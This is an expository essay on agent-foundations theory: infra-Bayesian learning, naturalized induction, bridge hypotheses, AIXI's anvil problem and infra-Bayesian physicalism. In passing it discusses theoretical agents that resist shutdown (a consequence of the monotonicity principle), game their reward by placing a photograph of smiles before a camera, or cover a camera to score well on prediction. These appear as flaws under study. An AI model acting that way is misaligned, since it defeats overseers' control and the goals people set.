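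They also study tasks that consist of separate episodes with a limited number of states. For these tasks they reduce the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2), so over a million episodes the factor is 1,000 instead of 10,000. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well.

Both papers assume that the same guarantees are available in every round, so no mistake can do permanent damage. Matolcsi says that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good theory of irreversible mistakes, and calls this a serious gap.

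### Low regret and foolish behaviour

A learner can have low regret on every hypothesis in its class and still behave foolishly in a world outside that class. In Matolcsi's central example (with numbers added here), an agent observes a sequence of bits. It loses 3 points for each 1 it observes and 1 point each time it presses a useless button. A sensible agent never presses the button. A foolish one presses it for as long as the bits go 1, 0, 1, 0, and stops for good once the pattern breaks.

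Suppose every hypothesis in the class treats all turns alike, such as "the chance of a 1 is at most 70 percent". If a hypothesis limits the chance of either bit, it makes a long alternating sequence extremely unlikely. If it sets no limit, the worst case is a 1 every turn, which loses 3 points, while alternating bits plus the button lose only 2.5 on average. The flaw therefore hardly affects the foolish agent's regret, even though the agent would press the button forever in a world that really alternates.

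Adding the even-bits hypothesis to the class solves this. Under that hypothesis, the sensible agent's worst case is a world that alternates, where it loses an average of 1.5 points per turn. The foolish agent would lose 2.5, so it no longer has low regret.

Partial hypotheses can help even with sequences that no hypothesis in the class fully describes. One example is the sequence with a 1 at every square-free number (a number not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else. About 61 percent of its bits are 1s. The class might include the true hypothesis "bits at multiples of 4 or 9 are 0, and the others may be anything". This hypothesis allows 1s on two thirds of the turns, so a sensible agent loses 2 points per turn in the worst case. An agent that pressed the button whenever it saw the square-free sequence would lose about 2.8 points per turn on that sequence. An agent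 with low regret therefore can't have this flaw. Matolcsi considers this a real improvement on classical theory, where a class without the exact sequence may give no such protection.

The protection fails when the world is much more favorable than the agent's hypotheses guarantee. In the guessing game, suppose the agent starts guessing on odd turns and is always right on them. It could then get half of the even bits wrong and still average 0.75 points per turn, which is what the even-bits hypothesis guarantees. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough unexplained good things happen, the regret bound no longer gives it a reason to keep away from the stove.

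Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove in order to explore, and that early chemists' experiments may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that the agent has already been burned many times and should still avoid the stove when the weather changes. Kosoy agreed that the regret bound alone doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. The prediction market supports this reply, since its forecasts of the even bits have to be good however lucky the agent is with the odd ones. But a general requirement that excludes the foolish behaviour has been hard to find. Kosoy proposed one but withdrew it, because two partial hypotheses can both be true when no single policy is best for both.

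Matolcsi suspects, without proof, that a good class would need hypotheses detailed enough to account for most of the good things that happen to the agent, and doubts that theory can establish which classes are realistic. If Matolcsi is right, much of the difficulty with complete hypotheses will return. Kosoy has no proof either, but is more optimistic because the success of deep learning across many subjects suggests that a prior can be both rich and practical.

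### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A more basic objection to the decision rule is that nobody plans a day around the worst case, such as having a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answers that an infra-Bayesian agent considers many hypotheses, one of which can set a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

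The same applies to the odd bits. Suppose the class also includes the hypothesis that even bits are 0 and each odd bit has at least a 60 percent chance of being 1. If this is true, guessing 1 on odd turns earns at least 0.6 points on average, compared with half a point for passing, and the guaranteed average rises to 0.8. A learner with low regret has to guess 1 on odd turns often enough to benefit if the hypothesis is true, but it can stop if the guesses keep failing.

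This is a good answer for regularities that the class includes, but for everything else the agent remains as cautious as the critics say. Kosoy defends the caution because it guarantees that, if a hypothesis is true, the agent will eventually earn at least about as much as it can secure under that hypothesis. Planning for the best case would give no such guarantee.

### The same trouble outside the world

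Very little of this depends on the agent being part of its world. Appel and Kosoy reject ordinary realizability because the complexity of the physical world is "far beyond that of the agent itself". That reason, like Kosoy's argument about practical learners, applies equally to an agent outside the world, and their formal agent is dualistic. Kosoy has said in discussion that even a dualistic agent is certain to have this problem if its environment contains other agents at least as complex as itself.

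Being inside the world matters more for randomness. Ingrid can profit from Omega's bet only if Omega can't predict her coin flip, and an embedded agent has to get its coin from the same world that Omega can inspect. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore don't give their agent a private source of randomness. To act at random, it has to consult a random number generator in the environment, which may be biased, insecure or missing. One of their examples is a nanobot too small to hold a good generator. Here small size limits how unpredictable the agent can be, not which hypotheses it can hold.

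An embedded agent may also face a predictor that has read its program. Diffractor and Vanessa represent this without modeling how the predictor works. They write down one environment for each policy the agent might have, in which the predictor predicts that policy, and use the whole set as a hypothesis. This alone is too pessimistic, because the worst case could include a false prediction. They therefore add a rule that the agent receives unlimited reward if it ever acts against the prediction. An environment with a false prediction then cannot be the worst case, so the agent plans as though the predictor were always right.

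Critics have complained that this assumes the desired answer rather than deriving it, and Kosoy has replied that later versions of the theory don't need the unlimited reward. With or without that reward, the agent has a usable hypothesis about something that may be much more complex than itself. But like AIXI's hypotheses, it is still about actions and observations. It doesn't describe a physical world in which the agent would have to work out which object it is. Kosoy took up that task later in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

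## An agent that must find itself in its own model

A learner that forms beliefs about physical objects, not just about its own actions and observations, has to work out which of those objects it is and how events in the world produce its observations. When researchers first described naturalized induction, between 2013 and 2015, most of their questions were about this problem. By 2018 they were focusing more on another problem, that the agent is too small to hold a true hypothesis.

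### Coloured fields and grey tiles

Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, uses a toy agent called Cai from an earlier post. Cai sees a series of coloured fields and has to predict the next ones. The fields are cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y), and they arrive in groups of four:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai suspects that a physical world produces the colours. It hypothesises that this world is a three-by-three grid of tiles, each black, white or grey, which change according to fixed laws. On this hypothesis, Cai is the middle tile, and the four fields in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

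Even a complete description of the tiles doesn't predict which colour Cai will see, because the tiles are black, white and grey while Cai sees cyan, yellow and magenta. Cai also needs a rule such as "black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta". A rule like this, which connects physical events to Cai's observations, is a bridge hypothesis. An agent needs similar rules for its own hardware. An AI that looked at its transistors under a microscope would still have to work out whether a positive voltage corresponded to the 1 or the 0 that it knew from the inside.

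A hypothesis with simpler physics can fit the same data if its bridge is more complicated. The last field in each group goes magenta, yellow, magenta, yellow. Cai can explain this with a fixed colour code and an eastern tile that alternates between grey and white. Or it can suppose that the eastern tile is always white, and that white in the east looks magenta on odd steps and yellow on even ones. Suppose the alternating tile adds 10 bits to the laws and the alternating code adds 12 bits to the bridge. If every extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, the first explanation is four times as probable as the second. If bits in the bridge count half as much, the second is 16 times as probable as the first.

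Both explanations make the same forecasts, so no sequence of colours will change those odds. The choice still matters if Cai cares about the tiles themselves or later gets a second sensor. A prior that penalises bridges too little would let Cai believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some experience. Too large a penalty would lead Cai to conclude that the world is made of cyan and yellow patches, because then the bridge is trivial.

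### Whether an agent can do without bridges

Bensinger doubts that complete physical knowledge would remove an agent's need for a bridge, even though the agent is itself a physical object. Learning requires one process that supplies new information and another that the information changes. With only the first, Cai would see colours but never form expectations. With only the second, it would have a fixed picture of the world and no way to correct it. With both but no bridge, it would collect colours but never use them to correct that picture. The world can consist of one kind of stuff even though the agent represents it in two formats.

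Bensinger knew of only one theory that might avoid bridges, *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai had proposed. An updateless agent chooses once how to respond to every possible observation, instead of revising its hypotheses as it observes. Supporters argued that such an agent could look for theorems of the form "if my program responds in this way, that world will turn out like this". Mathematical facts already have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's last theorem implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one, and we don't need a special rule connecting number theory to computers to see this. Critics replied that the agent would still have to recognize which physical processes run its program, and that it was unclear what it should do when someone gave it a new sensor.

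### The anvil problem

An agent that doesn't know which physical object it is may not realize that it can break. Fox's *Anvil Problem* cites a 2008 comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity. Yudkowsky's reason was that neither can conceive of an outside event changing its own computations. Fox adds that AIXI's definition assumes it will go on choosing the best action until its planning horizon, even if something predictably destroys the machine that runs it.

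The weaker of the two claims is that AIXI cannot represent the end of its observations. Wyeth and Hutter interpret the probability missing from priors like AIXI's as the chance that the interaction stops. AIXI can also represent death as a black screen with no reward forever, which is one of the simplest outputs a program can produce.

AIXI might still consider this outcome very unlikely. If the clause "after an anvil hits the camera, print black" adds 30 bits to a program, the longer program starts with about a billionth of the weight of the program without it, and nothing AIXI observes before the anvil falls will change the ratio. But if AIXI has watched anvils crush other robots, the shortest program probably applies one law to all robots, and an exemption for AIXI's own camera would add bits. People also learn about death from what happens to others. An agent without such evidence may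 well destroy itself, but any learner can make a fatal mistake about something it has never seen.

Yudkowsky's claim about computations is harder to answer. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates it with a robot that cleans up nuclear disaster sites, an example from Samuel Alexander. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. Suppose good behaviour in such a room earns 10 points, misbehaviour loses 100, and the radiation causes misbehaviour half the time. Entering the room then earns −45 points on average. But AIXI assumes it will choose its own future actions, so it plans to behave well and expects to earn 10. Each time the radiation makes it misbehave, it records a bad action followed by a bad result, then goes back in, again planning to behave well.

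Realizability, in the usual sense for agents that act, holds in this example because AIXI's hypothesis class contains the true environment, a room that rewards good actions and punishes bad ones. AIXI is wrong about whether it will carry out its own choices, which its hypotheses don't cover. Wyeth describes a variant, invented with Hutter, that can correct this without a bigger hypothesis class. At every step, it recalculates which actions it would have chosen. When the robot chose one action and did another, the variant treats the mismatch as a fact about the environment, so it can learn to avoid the room.

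### Three questions about an embedded learner

Solomonoff's theory specifies which environments a predictor might face (all computable ones), how to score it (by its log loss on the next bit) and how much weight each environment gets (more if its program is short). Soares looks for the same three things for a learner inside its world and finds that none is available.

If we treat possible worlds as programs, most of them don't contain a given agent, so it would be strange to judge the agent by how well it predicts all of them. We could test it only on worlds that embed it, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "embed". For example, a grid in Conway's Game of Life might run the agent's program in an easily recognizable form, at a thousandth of the speed, or in a form that only a very elaborate decoding could reveal, and it is unclear which of these should count as embedding the agent.

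Soares asks whether the agent's score should give it credit for building new sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict. An agent scored only on log loss could do very well by covering its camera and always predicting black. Scoring becomes harder when the world can alter the agent's internals or when the boundary between agent and world moves.

Scoring actions is also difficult, because it requires deciding what would happen if the agent acted differently. In Soares's example of the box with a thermometer, we have to decide whether the agent could have cracked the box without overheating. In AIXI's theory, this is easy, because we can feed a different action into the environment's program and run it. But if the agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic world, it only ever takes one action, and there is no separate input to change. Wyeth thinks this is a poor example,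 because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own hardware would learn that heavy computation causes heat. That may be true, but we would still need to define what the agent could have done.

The agent's prior should presumably favour simple worlds, but we can't define simplicity for possible realities until we know what a possible reality is. Soares expects that working out the right prior would also help to settle how an agent should take its own existence into account.

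Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model in 2012, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but they think it assumes too little to be a useful theory. Soares objects that the model requires a distribution that already describes our beliefs about the world, so it leaves open what those beliefs should be.

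### How size took the lead

Early descriptions of the problem do keep it apart from limits on computing. An online statement from around 2014 asks for a learner that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as reducible to the physical things it believes in. It has five subproblems:

- finding out where Solomonoff induction breaks down;
- choosing a form for hypotheses;
- deciding how wide a range of worlds they should cover;
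- finding priors for bridge hypotheses;
- allowing for the agent's own existence.

The statement leaves computational tractability and logical uncertainty to other lines of research on hypotheses and priors. It touches on realizability by requiring a range of worlds wide enough to allow for exotic physics such as time travel. The idea that an agent can't represent itself completely already appears too, but only in a footnote to the discussion of Cai.

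Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divide the subject in the same way in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI. In their formal statement of naturalized induction, they ask what problem the embedded agent faces, which environments embed it, what a simplicity prior over those environments would be, and how to score the agent. None of these questions concerns the agent's size. They cover logical uncertainty in a separate section.

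Soares's 2015 paper is a halfway point. Its abstract begins with an environment larger than the agent, but its section on naturalized induction begins with the three questions. Soares explains only afterwards that Solomonoff's method works by being larger than the environment, and adds that having to reason about a larger environment is "inherent to naturalized induction". Soares also treats logical uncertainty, which was a separate topic in 2014, as necessary for a solution, using the time-limited predictor as the example.

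*Embedded Agency* lists naturalized induction as one of seven problems in a broader category, "embedded world-models". Demski and Garrabrant introduce this category as the problem of making good models that "fit within an agent that is much smaller than the world". The first reason they give for its difficulty is that the true universe is not in the agent's hypothesis class. Realizability comes first in their list, logical uncertainty second and naturalized induction sixth. The seventh is anthropic reasoning, which concerns how many copies of oneself exist and was earlier part of naturalized induction. Realizability and logical uncertainty each have their own section, while naturalized induction gets a few paragraphs in a section on high-level models.

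The order of the list is weak evidence of what Demski and Garrabrant consider important, and they stress that the problems are entangled. They also say that the category includes modelling the world from the point of view of an observer inside it. The introduction is better evidence, because it defines the whole category by size. Their doubts about bridges may have contributed to the change. They point out that babies don't seem to learn by matching self-knowledge to separate hypotheses about the universe. They also cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who would say that such hypotheses describe the world as a "view from nowhere", which may be a strange view for an agent inside the world to take.

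### Giving Cai the exact laws and state

If non-realizability caused these difficulties, a true hypothesis should remove them. Suppose we put the exact laws and state of the grid into Cai's prior and give Cai unlimited computing power to work out the grid's entire history. Cai now knows the state of every tile at every step.

It doesn't yet know how the tiles correspond to the colours. There are 6 ways to match three shades with three colours and 24 ways to match the four fields with the four directions, which makes 144 possible bridges. If the tiles are as Cai originally supposed, the observations soon eliminate all but one:

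| Step | South | West | North | East | Cai sees | Bridges left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | white | white | grey | C Y Y M | 4 |
| 2 | black | white | white | white | C Y Y Y | 2 |
| 3 | black | white | black | grey | C Y C M | 1 |

If all 144 candidate bridges start with equal weight, Cai loses at most log2(144), or about 7.2 bits, by not knowing the right one. So not knowing the bridge does little harm once someone has listed the candidates. Cai's case is easy because we told it that each field shows one adjacent tile. For an agent made of transistors or neurons, nobody knows what the list should include, and exact physical laws don't supply one. If the list leaves out the right bridge, the agent's hypotheses include the true laws and the exact history but not the true distribution of its observations.

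*Location* also takes few bits to specify in a small world. If Cai doesn't know which of the nine tiles it is, there are at most 9 × 144 = 1,296 combinations, which take up to 10.3 bits to specify. Locating Cai gets harder if the world contains copies of it. Suppose that 1,001 copies each know everything about the world except which copy they are. They have all seen the same colours so far, but at the next step one will see cyan and the other 1,000 will see magenta.

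The convergence theorems don't determine what odds the copies should give. If the prior gives every copy equal weight, the one that sees cyan loses about 10 bits and the others lose almost nothing, for a total of about 11 bits. If the prior gives the two colours equal weight, each of the 1,001 copies loses one bit. Which prior is better therefore depends on whether we score the total loss or the loss of the copy that does worst. Soares's questions about scoring and priors remain open even for an agent that knows every physical fact. Bensinger wrote in 2014 that knowledge of one's own place in the world did not seem to be a solved problem.

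*Destruction* also remains a problem. If the laws imply that Cai's tile will fall apart at step 100, Cai can predict this event but still needs to know what it means for the colours. Bensinger holds that a complete bridge hypothesis should specify which physical states correspond to having no data at all. But a bridge on which the colours stop at step 100 and one on which they continue give the same probability to everything Cai will ever see, so no evidence can help Cai choose between them. Any belief Cai has about its own end must come from its prior or from its beliefs about other agents.

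Demski and Garrabrant show that choosing actions can also go wrong. In their example, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the world's program, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

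With enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". A proof of it would make the agent take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this. According to Löb's theorem, whenever we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can prove the statement. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the $5. More knowledge or time wouldn't help, because the agent already knows everything about its world and has reasoned without error.

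### Taking the truth away from a dualistic agent

We can also test the connection in the other direction. Alexei, the video-game player, stands outside his game, and we can leave the true game out of his prior while changing nothing else. If non-realizability produced the difficulties of naturalized induction, Alexei should now have them. Mostly he doesn't:

| Difficulty | Cai, with the exact laws and state | Alexei, without the true game |
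|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that never settle | no, once it has the right bridge | possible |
| Finding a bridge | yes, including one to its own hardware | only from hidden parts of the game to the screen |
| Finding itself, or choosing among copies | yes | no |
| Events that damage or destroy the agent | yes | no, though the game can end |
| Scoring its choices | yes | only when the goal is about more than the screen |

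Alexei's forecasts may oscillate forever, like those of the learner who used Laplace's rule on blocks of heads and tails. But he doesn't have to find himself in the game, and nothing in it can rewire his brain.

Two of the entries need a qualification. Alexei may have beliefs about things the screen doesn't show, such as an opponent's cards, and he then needs a rule that connects them to what it does show. This is a mild form of bridging, which statisticians routinely handle, and he would need the rule even if the true game were in his prior. He can also make a mistake he can't undo, by losing his last life, but he then only has to predict a frozen screen and not the end of his own thinking.

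The problem about goals affects dualistic agents whether or not their hypotheses are true. Soares considers an agent with a clear boundary around it whose reward depends on smiling faces in a video stream. It would probably put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera. Having the true laws in its prior would only help it find a better photograph. The problem comes from defining success by what the agent observes instead of by what happens.

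### Does the emphasis distort the problem?

The two tests support the charge that the emphasis on realizability distorts naturalized induction by replacing a question about what hypotheses should describe with one about how big they are. A researcher who thinks the agent is too small will look for ways to reason without a complete hypothesis, such as logical induction or credal sets. These are valuable for the agent's forecasts, but neither a market in mathematical statements nor a partial description of the observations identifies which physical object the agent is.

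Wyeth makes part of this case, arguing that some problems of embeddedness have "nothing to do with computational bounds". Examples include a world that corrupts the agent's source code and some kinds of reasoning from the agent's own existence or actions. Wyeth therefore studies an embedded agent with unlimited computing power. The agent uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions together with its percepts, and it plans only one step ahead so that it doesn't assume it will control its later actions. If a program with access to the oracle can describe the radiation's effects, this agent can learn that its actions go wrong in the contaminated room.

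An agent with a true hypothesis about itself can still make bad decisions. Wyeth uses an example from Diffractor, in which an agent wants to swim to another island. Arriving is worth 10, staying put is worth 8 and drowning is worth 0. The agent is an excellent swimmer and would certainly swim if it jumped in. But if it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it would choose to sink, jumping looks worth only 7, so it stays put and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will carry out its plan, but the same assumption leads it back into the radioactive room. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with almost complete trust in itself acts almost optimally in a deterministic environment. The proof has a gap, and Wyeth now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

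But any solution that someone could build must fit inside an agent and run in time. Wyeth concedes that a theory of unlimited embedded agents could be a "theory of nothing", because every agent in a world with limited computing power is limited as well. How the limits are relaxed might also matter, since an agent whose computing power grows faster than its environment's may behave differently from one whose power grows more slowly. A commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* expects that taking embeddedness seriously will make theories like AIXI "irrelevant or useless".

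Limits on computing also matter more once the agent appears in its own model. A dualistic agent can leave itself out, but an embedded agent that describes itself exactly has to describe a computation as demanding as its own. Wyeth and Hutter credit the reflective oracle with resolving joint AIXI's failures, since it brings the agent's own choices into the hypothesis class. This is good evidence that self-prediction and realizability are connected, but not evidence about bridges, because even the agent with the oracle receives its percepts through a labelled input and doesn't have to pick them out from among physical events.

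Updateless decision theory suggests that not knowing the bridge could be a case of logical uncertainty. If Cai knows the exact laws and state of the grid as well as its own program, it might search the grid for a process that runs the program and see which tiles supply the input. The bridge would then follow from what Cai already knows. If this worked for every agent, it would justify treating limits on reasoning as central to the subject. But the search needs a criterion for when a physical process runs a program, which is Soares's first question again. If the criterion allows any encoding, however elaborate, the search may find Cai's program in the apricot.

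Some of the disagreement is about the word "embedded". In an online discussion of MIRI's post, one participant pointed out that versions of AIXI with reflective oracles are already embedded and differ from real agents only in their resources. Another replied that those versions don't fit the post's description of embedded agents as non-Bayesian and limited in resources, and asked for clarification. Demski and Garrabrant list being smaller than the environment as one of the four features of an embedded agent, which makes size central to the subject. If an embedded agent is simply one that is part of its world, as in the earlier work, its size constrains the solution but isn't the source of the problem.

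The earlier questions also come first in practice, because we can't tell whether a hypothesis fits inside an agent until we know what the hypothesis has to specify. Cai's bridge took about 7 bits, and the position and timing of the Game of Life agent's sensor took 27. Nobody can give a figure for a robot or a person, because nobody has settled what a bridge from physics to their observations must contain.

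## A theory that joins the two problems: infra-Bayesian physicalism

An agent that searches the world for its own program needs a test for whether a physical process is running a given program. Kosoy and Appel proposed one in November 2021 as part of *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy has since renamed formal computational realism. This is the only detailed theory that connects naturalized induction to non-realizability through more than the agent's size. Its test works only if the agent's hypotheses leave some things without probabilities, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do.

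### Beliefs about programs and physics together

Each hypothesis covers the outputs of programs as well as the history of the physical world. If the agent considers three programs that each output one bit, there are 2^3 = 8 possible lists of outputs, and only one list is mathematically correct. The physical history can be in whatever terms suit the hypothesis, such as atoms, quantum fields or the cells of a grid. A hypothesis is then a credal set of distributions over pairs, each pair consisting of a list of outputs and a physical history. (The full theory also allows distributions whose probabilities add up to less than one.)

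The two halves of a hypothesis can depend on each other. Suppose someone starts a long calculation on a laptop. The agent may not know the result or the number that will appear on the screen, but it can be sure that the two will match. Some programs never finish and so have no output. Kosoy told Filan, the host of AXRP, that the list can give these programs any output, because nothing the agent observes could contradict it.

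### A calculator for one bit

Let P be a program that outputs 0 or 1, and let the physical world be a lamp that is on or off. In one universe, a calculator runs P and switches the lamp on if the output is 1. In another, there is no calculator and a coin toss sets the lamp. Kosoy and Appel propose that a universe runs P if it would look different had P's output been different. A calculator that shows the wrong result 10 percent of the time is an intermediate case.

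| Universe | Chance the lamp is on if P outputs 0 | Chance the lamp is on if P outputs 1 | Lowest probability that P runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| working calculator | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| faulty calculator | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| no calculator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column is the difference between the two chances. The faulty calculator behaves exactly like a device that copies P's output to the lamp 80 percent of the time and sets the lamp by a coin toss the other 20 percent, so P runs with probability at least 0.8.

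The *bridge transform* is the general procedure for working out whether the universe runs P. It adds to each possibility the set of P's outputs that the physical facts leave open. The universe runs P if only the actual output is open, but not if both 0 and 1 are. A set can be added only if the hypothesis still allows the result when P's output is changed to anything in the set and the lamp stays the same.

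With the working calculator, consider the case where P outputs 1 and the lamp is on. If both outputs were open, the hypothesis would also have to allow the lamp to be on when P outputs 0, which it doesn't. So only 1 can be open, and the universe runs P. Without a calculator, the lamp still depends on a coin toss when P's output is changed to 0. The hypothesis allows this, so both outputs can be open and P need not be running.

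This is a broad definition of running a program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. In a universe that doesn't run this calculation, nobody ever enters it into a working calculator, does it in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

### How the agent finds itself

The agent can obtain its own program the way a quine does. The program takes the agent's past observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. If a universe runs this program on a certain input, the agent exists there and observes that input.

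In Kosoy's example, an agent wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers what its program would do on seeing one, such as raising its left hand or its right. If the physical world would look different depending on which hand the program would raise, the universe runs the program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

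Cai, the middle tile in a grid of black, white and grey tiles, could use the same method instead of choosing from a list of 144 colour codes and directions. Suppose the middle tile's shade depends on the output of Cai's program. Cai can compare a grid in which its program responds to cyan by turning the tile black with one in which it responds by turning the tile white. If the two grids differ, Cai should expect to see cyan.

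This is an answer to Soares's question of what it means for a world to embed an agent. But a hypothesis still has to link the output of Cai's program to the tiles, and this link partly serves as a bridge hypothesis. Kosoy would start with a prior that allows every kind of link and use evidence to narrow it down. Some hypotheses in that prior would link Cai's program to the atoms of an apricot, and only their complexity would count against them.

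Kosoy expects the physical point of view to help with simplicity too. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. An agent whose hypotheses are about its own observations can describe this event in a few bits, as "all pixels are black", so the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black is only slightly more complex than the hypothesis that they don't. In a description of the physical world, the camera is a complicated object with no special status, so a law that refers to it is much longer and has a much lower prior probability.

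The number of copies has no meaning in this theory. Kosoy points out that a computer might do every step twice to catch errors, or have thicker wires, and that nobody can say when this would amount to a second copy. In the earlier example with 1,001 copies of Cai, one copy sees cyan next and the others see magenta. A physicalist Cai would conclude only that the world runs its program on both colours. It would not assign odds to seeing each colour, so the question of what those odds should be doesn't arise, though the theory hasn't answered it.

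### Why a single distribution fails

Kosoy argues that ordinary probabilities can't support the bridge transform. Suppose that, in the universe without a calculator, a Bayesian gives each output of P a probability of 1/2. The lamp has nothing to do with P, so the transform should allow that P isn't running. If P isn't running, both outputs are possible, and the test lets us change the output to 1 in every case, which gives a distribution in which P outputs 1 with certainty. But the Bayesian's hypothesis is a single distribution in which that probability is 1/2, so the test fails. The only complete distribution that passes is one in which P runs.

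The same happens with any single distribution and any number of programs. If an output is possible in cases where the actual output is different, changing those cases to that output makes it more probable than the hypothesis says it is. As Kosoy summarizes it, more or less every program then counts as running all the time. The agent would find its own program running on every possible input, so it would learn nothing about what it is going to see. A hypothesis that assigns no probabilities to P's outputs avoids this, because the changed distribution is still in the hypothesis's set of distributions.

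The agent's choices raise a similar difficulty. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program follows that policy. If its hypothesis already predicts what it will do, most policies leave no possibilities, which counts as a perfect outcome in the theory. The agent would then favour policies because they contradict its beliefs. It therefore also has to avoid assigning probabilities to its own future behaviour.

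### Does naturalized induction need non-realizability?

Kosoy once gave the argument from size as a simpler reason why naturalized induction needs infra-Bayesianism. Ogren makes a similar claim about embedded agents with a single probability distribution. The agents with reflective oracles are a counterexample to any version of the argument meant to cover every embedded agent.

The argument from the bridge transform's failure is separate and doesn't depend on the agent's size. The world with the lamp has two physical states and one program, so almost any agent could store a complete description of it. More memory or computing time wouldn't help a Bayesian.

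Having a true hypothesis wouldn't help. Suppose that P outputs 1, and that an ideal reasoner studying the universe that has no calculator knows this. Its one hypothesis is that P outputs 1 and that the lamp depends on a fair coin. This hypothesis is true and gives the correct probability of seeing the lamp on. Realizability therefore holds, but the transform still counts P as running, though nothing in that universe runs it.

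Kosoy and Appel's partial reply is that a reasoner in the universe that has worked out P's output has run P in the process, so the transform gives the right result. Ogren expresses the same idea by requiring that a hypothesis not contain the fact that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it. This is reasonable for agents that have to calculate what they know. But an ideal Bayesian is certain of every mathematical fact without calculating anything, and for such an agent the transform can't distinguish the programs that run from those that don't.

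The theory therefore requires the agent to be uncertain about the outputs of programs and to represent that uncertainty without single probabilities, but it doesn't require the truth to be missing from the agent's hypotheses. This reading fits Kosoy's account to Filan, in which physicalism takes a notion of logical uncertainty from infra-Bayesianism and applies it to naturalized induction.

The simplest cases also may not need credal sets. The table for the lamp used only two ordinary distributions, one for each output of P. A hypothesis could take P's output as an input, just as AIXI's hypotheses take actions as inputs without giving them probabilities. Credal sets become more useful when many programs have outputs that constrain one another and the agent knows only some of these constraints.

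The two problems are connected through a shared tool. To handle non-realizability, Kosoy and Appel developed hypotheses that leave some things without probabilities. These hypotheses also give a meaning to the question of which programs a universe runs. That question would arise even for an agent that had the whole truth among its hypotheses.

### An agent that can never prefer less

In this theory, an agent's goals depend on which programs run and what those programs output, so the agent can care about people it never observes by caring about the computations that make up their lives. The main objection is to the *monotonicity principle*, under which an agent can never prefer that fewer programs run. Kosoy called this the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

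The principle follows from the test. In the universe without a calculator, P need not be running, but it might be. If only the actual output is possible, there is no other output to change it to, and the test is passed automatically. Kosoy explains that a true description can leave out finer detail. A description of tennis balls leaves out their atoms, and one of quantum fields may leave out something smaller still, which could be running any program. So the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't.

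This matters because the agent plans for the worst case. Suppose it counts a loss of 10 if a program that simulates a person in agony runs anywhere. It can press a button that starts this program and also gives a child an ice cream, worth a gain of 1. If it doesn't press the button, the worst case is that the program is already running somewhere, for a loss of 10. If it does, the loss is 10 − 1 = 9, so it presses the button.

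The agent would also regard the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, and could never object to creating another, separate world, however miserable. An agent that cared only about its own experiences would regard its own death as the worst outcome, so it would keep away from falling anvils, but it might also resist being shut down.

The ice cream example comes from *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, an online critique that blames worst-case reasoning more than physicalism. Its only added assumption is that the badness of identical suffering grows more slowly than the number of copies. Suppose it grows with the square root of that number. If the agent assumes that a trillion copies of the suffering person already exist in places it hasn't observed, one more adds about half a millionth of the badness of the first. The agent doesn't assume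 that hidden ice creams exist, because those would be good. So a small benefit outweighs the extra suffering.

Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent allows that anything might be running somewhere. The theory allows this so that hypotheses behave well when the agent adds detail to them. Kosoy conjectures that this is important for learning but does not know whether it is necessary.

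Kosoy and Appel had considered several responses to the problem. One was that humans may not be perfect physicalists, which would explain why their preferences break the rule. Another was that the formalism may be wrong. A third was that an agent might seem to prefer death to a bad life only because it isn't certain that death is the end. The last was that people should accept the consequences. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every known solution still required accepting something philosophically strange, but that the theory remained the best guess about naturalized induction.

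### Ogren's revision

Ogren's 2025 post removes the monotonicity principle, using mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy. It keeps the original procedure as the *liberal bridge transform* and adds a *conservative* one. Roughly, the conservative transform selects the possibilities in which the physical facts leave open as many outputs as the test allows. A program then runs only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must.

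In the universe without a calculator, the agent can now be certain that P isn't running. If it has no reason to think that the program simulating agony is running either, pressing the button has a loss of 9 and not pressing it has a loss of 0, so it doesn't press. Agents that care about their own experiences also gain more freedom in what they can care about. Under the original theory, an agent whose program ran on several different histories could care only about its best-off copy.

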